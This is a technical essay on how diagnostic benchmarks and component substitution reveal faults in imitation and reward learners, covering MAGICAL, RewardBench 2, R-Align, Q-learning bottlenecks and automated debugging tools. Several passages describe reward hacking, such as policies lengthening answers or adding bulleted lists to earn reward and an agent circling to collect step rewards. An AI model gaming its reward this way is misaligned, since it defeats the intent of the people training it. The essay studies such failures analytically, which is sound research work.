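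In Parabola, the agent moves right by 0.05 at each step and chooses how far to move up or down, so as to follow a curve $p(x) = Ax^2 + Bx + C$ with random coefficients. It starts on the curve, and the expert never leaves it. The height $y$ therefore equals $p(x)$ in every demonstrated state, and two different rules fit the demonstrations perfectly:

$$a = p(x + 0.05) - y, \qquad a = p(x + 0.05) - p(x).$$

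The rule on the left corrects earlier errors, and the rule on the right carries them forward. Suppose every move the agent makes is too large by a small amount $e$. With the left-hand rule, the agent is always off by $e$, and its squared errors over 20 steps add up to $20e^2$. With the right-hand rule, it is off by $e$, then $2e$, then $3e$, and so on, and the total is $2{,}870e^2$, more than 140 times as large. The expert never makes errors, so its demonstrations can't teach the agent to correct them.

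Sort needs a different explanation. Every episode starts with the numbers in random order, so a wrong swap leads only to an ordering that the expert has also started from. The policy may fail because the demonstrations contain so few swaps. Putting four items in order takes 1.92 swaps on average, and the expert spends the other 6.08 of its eight steps leaving the sorted list alone. A policy that never changed the list would agree with the expert 76% of the time. Its average return would be exactly 1/3, the same as a random policy's, so its normalised score would be 0. That matches the result, but the scores don't show whether the learned policy behaved this way.

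The code could also be at fault. Freire and colleagues tested only one implementation of behavioural cloning, and it came from the same library as the one GAIL implementation that did badly on Parabola. The other two GAIL implementations did well on that task.

Whatever the causes were, "generalisation" does not seem to be a single ability. Behavioural cloning beat most reward learners on ProcGoal and lost to most of them on Parabola and Sort. A single ability that never hurts performance can't produce this reversal, for the same reason that a single resource can't produce DD2. Continuous inputs don't fully explain the losses either, since behavioural cloning matched the expert on LargestSum, where the inputs are continuous but each episode has only one decision. Its pass on ProcGoal supports the narrower claim that it can learn a rule about relative position and apply it in new places.

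### Changing one thing at a time

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) is designed to test some kinds of generalisation separately. It has eight tasks in which a simulated robot drives around a flat workspace and pushes coloured blocks. People demonstrated each task ten times in one fixed arrangement. The researchers then tested the learners in that arrangement and in variants that each changed one aspect, such as the blocks' colours.

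A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is what a robot that did nothing would get. All episodes of a variant have the same length, so the end of an episode gives nothing away about the goal. These are the average scores across tasks:

| Test environment | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions shifted by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Positions completely random | 0.14 | 0.22 |
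| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Both learners performed fairly well with new shapes and poorly with new positions. With completely random positions, scores were close to zero on every task except the two simplest. GAIL did better than behavioural cloning in every row except new colours, where it kept 38% of its original score while behavioural cloning kept 61%. The scores vary widely between tasks, so this reversal is only suggestive.

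In one task, the robot has to find the block whose colour doesn't match the region around it and push it out. Toyer and colleagues noticed that the trained agent drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. That arc works in the original arrangement because the odd block is always in the same place. A good score there would show that the agent can reproduce a movement, but not that it can identify the odd block.

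Changing the camera gave more evidence that there are several kinds of generalisation. By default, the robot always appears at the same point in its field of view, facing the same way. Policies trained with this view often learned to turn until the goal was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the goal is. With a fixed view of the workspace instead, GAIL's score with random positions fell from 0.22 to 0.03, but its score with new colours rose from 0.27 to 0.39, a gain that averaging the two scores would hide.

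Even a variant that changes only one aspect can test more than one ability. A robot can ignore colour when pushing a block into a corner but needs it to sort blocks by colour. A low score with new colours can therefore mean that the agent ignores colour or that it pays too much attention to it. Toyer and colleagues saw agents freeze or go the wrong way when an object had a new colour, which suggests that the agents paid too much attention to colour in those cases.

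MAGICAL also shows how much a pass can depend on the data. Behavioural cloning scored only 0.64 in the original arrangement after ten human demonstrations. It reached expert-level scores in DERAIL after 500,000 steps of perfect demonstrations, so those scores are weak evidence of how it would perform with the amount of data people usually provide.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Researchers now have direct evidence on whether passing predicts success elsewhere, from comparing reward models' benchmark scores with the results of using those models. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model is given one good answer and three bad ones and passes if it gives the good one the highest reward, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About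 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, which reduces the risk that they were in a reward model's training data.

The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to rank every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer over another.

Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They tested 113 reward models with 16 answers per prompt. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, averaged over several other tests. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts success at a closely related task.

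They then used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The results fall into four groups (the last two columns use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column make sense):

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
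| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built from a different version of Llama | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers. But training with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2. Within the first group, higher benchmark scores did not visibly improve the policy.

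The scores that Malik and colleagues list give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result across all 17 models. That figure depends heavily on the worst reward model, which scored 6.1 and ruined the policy. Without that model, the correlation is 0.21. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it is a poor guide to choosing among decent ones for PPO.

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a "prerequisite" for good training but "not sufficient". They trace the poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, in either their starting models or their training prompts. They did not establish why a mismatch does so much harm. One plausible reason is that PPO, unlike best-of-N selection, keeps changing the policy to earn more reward. The policy can therefore come to write answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, even if it scores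 the original answers accurately. Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of using the finished model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found an equally weak link in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, where they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a measure that doesn't penalize a reward model for ranking a worse answer above a better one, as long as the worse answer's reward is below the policy's average. Training generally doesn't make such an answer more likely, so the mistake should do little harm. This measure usually predicted improvement better than accuracy did, but its correlations were still below 0.4.

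*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar finding at a larger scale. A higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to better results after training, and the reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

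### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can pass the same tests and have opposite effects on a policy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B, both of which write an explanation before choosing the better of two answers. Their accuracies on three benchmarks were almost identical:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
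| RewardBench 2 (in pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Lai and colleagues then trained the same policy with each one, using the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse as training went on.

In one example, a reward model compares a kind answer and a clinical answer to a person who is upset about a presentation that went badly. The model correctly prefers the kind answer, but its stated reason is that the answer uses a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements could earn more reward by adding bulleted lists, whether or not it became any kinder.

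Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. They used another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, to write a reference explanation for each comparison and to judge whether the reward model's explanation matched it. Depending on the benchmark, the explanations did not match for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

They also scored reward models by how often both the choice and the explanation were right. Across seven reward models, this score correlated with the performance of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

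The contrast between the two measures depends largely on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the published HelpSteer3 scores is 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. The other six reward models were all versions of Qwen3. So accuracy was quite a good guide among similar models but failed to identify the one model with an unusual fault. That is a serious weakness, because finding such faults is the main reason to run a diagnostic. But seven models are too few to show that the stricter score would work in general.

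The stricter score also has problems. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the same choice can have several valid reasons, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. A written explanation may also differ from what determined the choice. Still, training reward models to get both the choice and the explanation right produced better policies than training them on the choice alone. With reward models built from Qwen3-14B, the policy's average score was 61.7 when the reward model was trained on both and 59.4 when it was trained only on the choice.

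Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed *Personalized RewardBench* to rule out shortcuts. In each of its 2,830 pairs, both answers are good in general, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best reward model chose correctly about 75% of the time.

Ma and colleagues checked whether writing style alone could reveal the right answer. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as the frequency of words like "the" and "of", were 61% to 65% accurate. The researchers take this as evidence against a shortcut, but some reward models were no more accurate than these classifiers. They also had a language model reword every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is more convincing evidence.

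Ma and colleagues used the same six reward models to see whether the benchmark predicts success elsewhere. They ranked the models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the answers they led to, either through best-of-16 selection or through PPO, and calculated four measures of agreement between the rankings:

| Measure of agreement | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 |
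| Weighted Kendall's tau | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) | 0.92 | 0.93 |

These values are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but the evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' description of the benchmark as a faithful predictor. Ranking six models at random would give a rank correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. A single model can also change the conclusion. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both practical tests, and without it the rank correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

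The NDCG score looks impressive because the metric gives most of the credit for ranking the best model first. With six models, a ranking that put the best one first and the other five in reverse order would still score 0.90. Ma and colleagues measured each model's accuracy precisely, with narrow error margins based on hundreds of comparisons, but six models may still be too few to establish a correlation.

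### When a pass is strong evidence

A pass is strong evidence against a fault when a learner with that fault would very probably have failed. Let $f$ be the probability of the fault before the test, $q$ the probability that a faulty learner passes, and $s$ the probability that a sound learner passes. Then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{f q}{f q + (1 - f)s}.$$

Suppose that $f$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.95. If a faulty learner passes only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the probability of the fault from 0.3 to 0.02. If it passes half the time, the probability falls only to 0.18. If it always passes, the probability rises slightly, to 0.31.

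A learner biased towards prolonging episodes always passes EarlyTerm+, so passing that task isn't evidence against the bias. Passing EarlyTerm− as well is strong evidence against it.

A learner can also pass a diagnostic by luck. If the preference learner's random starting reward made it equally likely to stay or leave, it would pass both EarlyTerm tasks in a quarter of runs. One run that passed both would therefore be weak evidence of learning, but 15 such runs in a row would be nearly impossible by chance.

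The same reasoning explains why accuracy didn't reveal the flaw in RRM-32B. If better answers usually have better formatting, a reward model that judges by formatting will pass most of the time. A more revealing test would include many pairs in which the better answer is plainly formatted and the worse one has a neat list. MAGICAL similarly detects memorised movements by randomising positions, because an agent that always drives along the same arc will almost certainly fail when the blocks are somewhere else.

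Passing a diagnostic suite isn't enough to predict success on a general task, because the task may depend on abilities the suite doesn't test. Suppose the task needs 15 abilities, each independently missing with probability 0.1, and the suite tests ten of them perfectly. Before any tests, the probability that the learner has all 15 is $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$. Passing all ten tests raises it substantially, to $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, but the learner would still fail the task about two times in five.

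Even this calculation assumes that parts which work well separately also work well together, which was not true of the policy and the mismatched reward models in the experiments by Malik and colleagues.

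## What must be added to a failed test to locate the fault?

An engineer who suspects a component can replace it and run the same task again. This is component substitution, and it takes four steps:

1. Run the original learner with several seeds. Keep the environment, the human data and the training budget the same from then on.
2. Replace one component. An exact version, such as the true reward, removes every error the component could make. An alternative version, such as another policy optimiser, makes errors of its own, but probably different ones.
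3. Retrain everything that depends on the component, because a policy keeps its old habits after an engineer repairs the reward it learned from.
4. Compare the scores, put the original component back and replace another one.

If replacing a component with a correct one removes the failure, the original component contributed to it. The original may still be faulty if the failure remains. For example, a learner with a wrong reward and an optimiser that learns nothing will fail even when given the true reward.

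Each repair that Freire and colleagues tried on Branching was an informal substitution, because it changed one part of the preference learner's training but not the task.

### Exact steps in Q-learning

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, had used substitution systematically on ordinary reinforcement learning a year before DERAIL. (Justin Fu also led the work on AIRL.) Q-learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. In each round, the program computes a target for each value,

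$$y(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and fits a neural network to the targets. Researchers had several explanations for why this can go wrong. The network may be too small to fit the targets, the agent sees only a sample of the states, the targets move whenever $Q$ changes, and the mix of states shifts as the policy changes.

Fu and colleagues wrote three versions of the program, which differ in how much of each round is exact:

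| Version | How it computes the targets | What it fits the network to |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | From the known rewards and dynamics | Every state and action |
| Sampled | From sampled steps | A fresh sample |
| Replay | From sampled steps | A sample of stored past experience |

The replay version closely resembles DQN. The paper tested the programs on eight environments small enough to calculate the true values, including grids and a simplified pendulum. It calls this unit testing, and the name fits better here than it does for DERAIL, because a step computed exactly can't cause a failure.

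In the exact version, only the network and the learning procedure can cause errors. To separate these two, Fu and colleagues compared the learned values with the best approximation of the true values that the same network could represent. Small networks often learned values that were much less accurate than this approximation. This is probably because the network has to represent all the intermediate estimates as well as the final one, which would also make larger networks easier to train. The values diverged, meaning they kept growing, in only 0.9% of the experiments with networks.

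Learning from too few samples produced worse policies, and taking too many training steps per sample led to overfitting. Using the true values to stop each round of fitting at the best point raised returns modestly.

Moving targets mattered less than many had thought. Fu and colleagues slowed the targets by mixing each new one with the old estimate. In most cases this only slowed learning, but for the two smallest networks it slightly improved the final results. A test with only one size of network would have missed that moving targets are mostly harmless with a large network but somewhat harmful with a small one. The shift in the mix of states was also hardly related to returns.

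The researchers also varied the network size in a standard algorithm on simulated robots. Large networks again did best and divergence was again rare, so these results, at least, were not limited to tiny environments.

### Two reward models and two optimisers

Here are invented scores for two reward models, each combined with two policy optimisers. The original learner uses model A and optimiser 1:

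| | Optimiser 1 | Optimiser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reward model B | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Replacing reward model A with B raises the score by 0.65 whichever optimiser the learner uses, while replacing the optimiser adds only 0.05, so the fault is in A.

Now suppose that the scores, again invented, were these:

| | Optimiser 1 | Optimiser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
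| Reward model B | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Model A works with optimiser 2, and optimiser 1 works with model B. Only the pairing of A with optimiser 1 fails, so neither component is at fault alone. An engineer who replaced only the reward model would see the score rise from 0.20 to 0.85 in both cases and blame A in both. One who replaced only the optimiser would blame optimiser 1 in the second case, with equally good evidence.

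The interaction measures how much the effect of one replacement depends on the other component:

$$I = (S_{B2} - S_{A2}) - (S_{B1} - S_{A1}).$$

It is $0.65 - 0.65 = 0$ in the first table and $0 - 0.65 = -0.65$ in the second. Scores like those in the second table could arise if A's rewards for good and bad behaviour differ by only 0.01, optimiser 1 uses rewards as they are, and optimiser 2 rescales them first. Whether this is a fault in A or in optimiser 1 depends on which of them was supposed to set the scale.

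Interactions take more runs to measure than differences between two combinations. If the scores in each combination have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the engineer uses 15 seeds per combination, the standard error is 0.11 for the difference and 0.15 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference would take twice as many seeds.

Fu and colleagues give a textbook example of divergence that works in the same way. There are two states and all rewards are zero, so the correct values are zero too. The learner stores a single weight $w$ and estimates the values of the states as $w$ and $2w$. If it sees only the step from state 1 to state 2, each update replaces $w$ with $2\gamma w$. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and that state 2 leads back to state 1. The result then depends on both the data and how the learner stores its values:

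| | Sees only the step from 1 to 2 | Sees both steps equally often |
|---|---|---|
| One shared weight | Values grow by 80% per update | Values shrink by 28% per update |
| A separate value for each state | Values stop changing after one update | Values shrink by 10% per update |

Either more complete data or separate values would prevent the divergence.

Reward learners have a similar problem when training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a reward model that learns from comparisons of the original language model's answers. Even unlimited comparisons of those answers may not lead to the best policy, because the policy starts to write different answers as it trains. Repeatedly correcting the reward model for the current policy, without new human data, gave a higher final reward, while ordinary PPO training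 stagnated.

The right reward may also depend on the stage of training. *RHyVE* (2026) examines rewards written by language models. In a task with a simulated robot arm and a cabinet, switching rewards partway through training worked better than using the final reward from the start. *RHyVE* also tested the final reward with its scale corrected, in case the benefit came from a difference in scale between the rewards. Scale explained only part of the benefit. Using only the early or only the late part of the schedule also failed.

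A two-by-two test can also rule out an explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) studies language models that learn from their own judgements of their answers. In one experiment, an attack on this process cut two final scores from 90.1% to about 50%. The researchers tried two very different outside models for constructing the attack and two for evaluating the results. All four combinations gave scores between 49.9% and 52.5%, so the collapse did not depend on the choice of outside model, at least for the one attack and dataset tested. In other experiments, they froze the model's judge while the policy kept learning, which separates the effect of a changing judge from that of ordinary training.

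### More than fifty choices at once

Two versions of each of ten components already give 1,024 combinations. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared more than 50 design choices, so they sampled combinations at random. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks with simulated robots. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it, which is roughly what an engineer could expect after trying 13 random settings of everything else. This keeps an option from looking bad just because it doesn't suit one set of defaults, as can happen in DERAIL.

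One of the choices was the regulariser, a technique that keeps the discriminator from becoming too accurate for the policy to learn from. Agents without a regulariser did worse on the harder tasks, but they improved significantly when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy optimiser. An engineer who kept the usual learning rate and added a regulariser would have seen an improvement and might have concluded that every such learner needs one. For this reason, Orsini and colleagues warn that changing one choice while keeping related ones fixed can be misleading.

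In five of the tasks, longer episodes went with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, the always-positive reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, had a large advantage on these tasks. Adding the absorbing state removed the advantage, so it came mostly from termination bias, in this case a bias towards long episodes, and not from better imitation.

The best reward formula also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's formula worked best with demonstrations from a trained agent, but the always-positive formula worked best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. The comparison is confounded because the human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, while the learners had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The result is still a reason for caution about DERAIL,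 whose demonstrations all come from an optimal policy.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) divides these algorithms more finely. One component estimates how much more often the expert takes an action in a given state than the policy does, and another turns this ratio into a reward. An engineer can then replace the reward formula and keep the rest of the discriminator.

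### When an improvement has another cause

A replacement often changes more than the engineer intended. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2021), Chen, Toyer and colleagues tested whether imitation learners benefit from representation learning, which trains part of a network to extract useful information from images. They combined five such methods with behavioural cloning, and also tried them with GAIL, on ten tasks.

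Many methods of this kind also use augmentation, which alters the training images, for example by shifting or rotating them. Chen and colleagues therefore included learners with augmentation alone. On a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, plain behavioural cloning scored 452 and a version with a pretrained network scored 907. Behavioural cloning with augmentation but no pretraining scored 874, so the gap between the first two scores is not strong evidence for pretraining.

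Augmentation didn't always help, as the scores on a task called finger-spin show:

| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 940 | 730 |
| GAIL | 0 | 868 |

The researchers believe that image augmentation hurt behavioural cloning because the right action depends on the finger's angle, which rotating the image obscures. GAIL failed completely without augmentation, presumably because its discriminator became too accurate. However, the two methods didn't use augmentation in quite the same way. GAIL used augmented images only for the discriminator, because the researchers couldn't train it reliably when they augmented the policy's images too.

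The benefit of representation learning also depended on the task. Training the representation alongside behavioural cloning gave a higher average score than augmentation alone in 14 of 15 combinations of method and task in one benchmark suite. But one of those methods scored 0.02 on a MAGICAL task where augmentation alone scored 0.80. A component that helps a learner on one small task may therefore make it fail on another.

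### Removing part of a trained network

Ablation removes a part instead of supplying a better one. A common version sets a unit's activity in a trained network to zero. Hanna and colleagues point out that activity is seldom exactly zero in normal use, so the change can push the rest of the network outside its usual range. A drop in performance may then be unrelated to what the unit does.

Suppose, for example, that a reward network measures the quality of an answer as a number $x$ between 0 and 4, and outputs

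$$\hat r = \max(0,\; x + h - 5),$$

where the unit $h$ is always 5. The output is then just $x$, and $h$ carries no information because it never changes. But setting $h$ to zero makes every reward zero, and an engineer might conclude that the unit detects quality.

Using the unit's average activity instead would avoid the mistake here. But the average can be unusual too. A unit that is always −1 or 1 may have an average of 0, a value it never takes. Activation patching copies the unit's activity from another input, so the value is always one the unit takes, but its combination with the other units' values may still be abnormal. If two units always agree, copying a value into only one of them can make them disagree.

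Even a clean ablation shows only that the network needs a part, not that the part is enough. For example, a reward model needs the layer that takes in the words to score answers, but that layer can't score them alone. Ablation can also miss a part that has a backup. If two units measure length and the next layer uses the larger value, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. To show that a part is enough, researchers have to keep it and disrupt the rest, as they have done with circuits in language models.

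### Automated diagnosis

Engineers can automate some of this work. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) presents a tool that looks for symptoms in a program and links them to likely causes. One check recalculates the Q-learning targets from the original formula and compares them with the program's targets. A mismatch locates the fault well because the formula defines that step exactly.

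Most symptoms have more than one possible cause. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions as code. They trained an agent on each function for a few hundred episodes, applied diagnostic rules to the results, and asked the model to revise the function up to three times. One rule flagged possible reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes. Another flagged that the reward might be too weak if the average reward was below 0.1 and the agent succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes.

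The rule for reward hacking fits one clear case, in which the function paid 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and succeeded only about 5% of the time. On two grid tasks that involve keys and doors, average success rates were as follows:

| What the language model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
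| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the general list, which doesn't depend on the fault. The specific diagnosis added 10 and 16 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically clear. Wang and colleagues later gave the same general advice before the first attempt as well. They compared results with and without revision for three language models on both tasks, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

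The rules also raised false alarms. The tasks where simulated robots run or hop have no criterion for success, so the recorded success rate is always zero, even though rewards run into the thousands. This combination triggered the warning about reward hacking after every test run, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward functions. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these tasks, but this brought no reliable improvement. On the hopping task, revision under the original rules reached a return of 525, while training on the default reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. The main problem was short training, which none of the rules could detect.

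On KeyCorridor, removing the reward hacking rule raised the success rate from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is also due to false alarms, but the comparison used only three seeds. In the same experiment, success fell from 71% to 18% when they removed a rule that had never been active. That rule required more than 1,000 episodes, and the test runs had 500. Since a 53-point drop coincided with removing an inactive rule, the 29-point rise could easily be chance.

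A better experiment tested every combination of five reward functions and five seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward function explained about 96% of the variation in success (95% interval: 66% to 100%), so rewriting a bad function should help. On the hopping task, it explained only about 7%. Because each combination was run only once, the researchers could not separate chance from interactions between reward function and seed. Together, chance and interactions accounted for 63% of the variation on the hopping task and 50% on KeyCorridor.

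Other systems try to find the step at which an agent went wrong. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to list its own mistakes after each attempt and quote from the step where each one occurred. A program checks the quotations. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each type of mistake is associated with failure, and training penalises the mistakes accordingly.

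An association isn't necessarily a cause. An agent that has lost track of its task might keep opening the same drawer. Repeated opening would predict failure, but preventing it would not help the agent remember the task. Zhu and colleagues checked the fault locations their method picked out by asking another language model to mark the decisive mistake in each failed attempt. The method's ranking of steps scored 0.494, where 1 means always ranking the marked step first and 0.5 is the score for ranking it second. A random ranking scored 0.266. The method agreed fairly well with the other model, but nobody changed the marked step to see whether the attempt would then succeed.

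Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, ran a test in which they knew the right answer. Their system, Recuris, gives a language model agent a memory with four parts: stored skills, a record of progress, a rule for when to supply a skill, and checks that decide whether a goal is complete. They deliberately broke one part and asked a language model which part was at fault. The percentages of correct answers were:

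| Evidence | Skills | Progress record | Rule for supplying skills | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.0 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Transcript | 61.1 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Detailed record of the memory's activity | 72.2 | 83.3 | 38.9 | 64.8 |

Always naming the same part would average 33.3%. Even the detailed record led to the wrong part about a third of the time. The transcript was useless for locating faults in the rule, because it contains no trace of a skill that should have appeared but didn't. The test was small, with nine cases per part, and it left out the checks because breaking them caused no real failures on this benchmark. Still, it suggests that a score alone, which is all DERAIL records, is poor evidence about which component failed.

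### Is a successful repair enough?

When Recuris attributes a real failure to one of these parts, Yu and colleagues call the attribution a "repair decision rather than a claim of causal identification". Several parts may have contributed, and Recuris chooses those where a change seems most likely to help. It keeps the change only if the failed task now succeeds and results on a set of other tasks don't get noticeably worse.

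A repair can work well without anyone knowing the cause. In one series of repairs, success on 86 unseen customer service tasks rose from 54.1% to 71.5%. Yu and colleagues also removed different sets of skills from one repaired memory. The score changed by −2.3 to +1.7 points, which could be chance, so the memory as a whole helped although no single skill was responsible.

That may be enough for an engineer with one learner to repair. In the second two-by-two table, replacing either the reward model or the optimiser solves the problem, so the engineer can choose whichever is easier to replace. But an engineer who replaces the optimiser and blames it for the failure may later use reward model A with another optimiser that doesn't rescale rewards, and the failure will return.

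A repair can also hide a fault by adding an opposite one. Adding a large constant to every reward could stop a learner from leaving EarlyTerm+ too early, but it would make the learner fail EarlyTerm−.

A useless repair can pass a test by luck. If an engineer tries 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. Small tests can also lead to useful repairs being rejected. Recuris checked for harm on 10 to 14 tasks, where two runs of an identical memory could differ by about 12 points. It rejected three changes that later proved helpful on the 86 unseen tasks.

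Identifying the cause takes more work, but it lets the engineer predict what will happen in cases they haven't tried. Suppose the engineer thinks a positive offset in the reward makes a GAIL implementation fail EarlyTerm−. If that's right, removing the offset should fix the failure, and adding it to an implementation that passes should make that implementation fail in the same way, by staying for all ten steps. Yu and colleagues deliberately broke their system's memory component to test a diagnosis, and the same method is much easier to use in an environment with three states.
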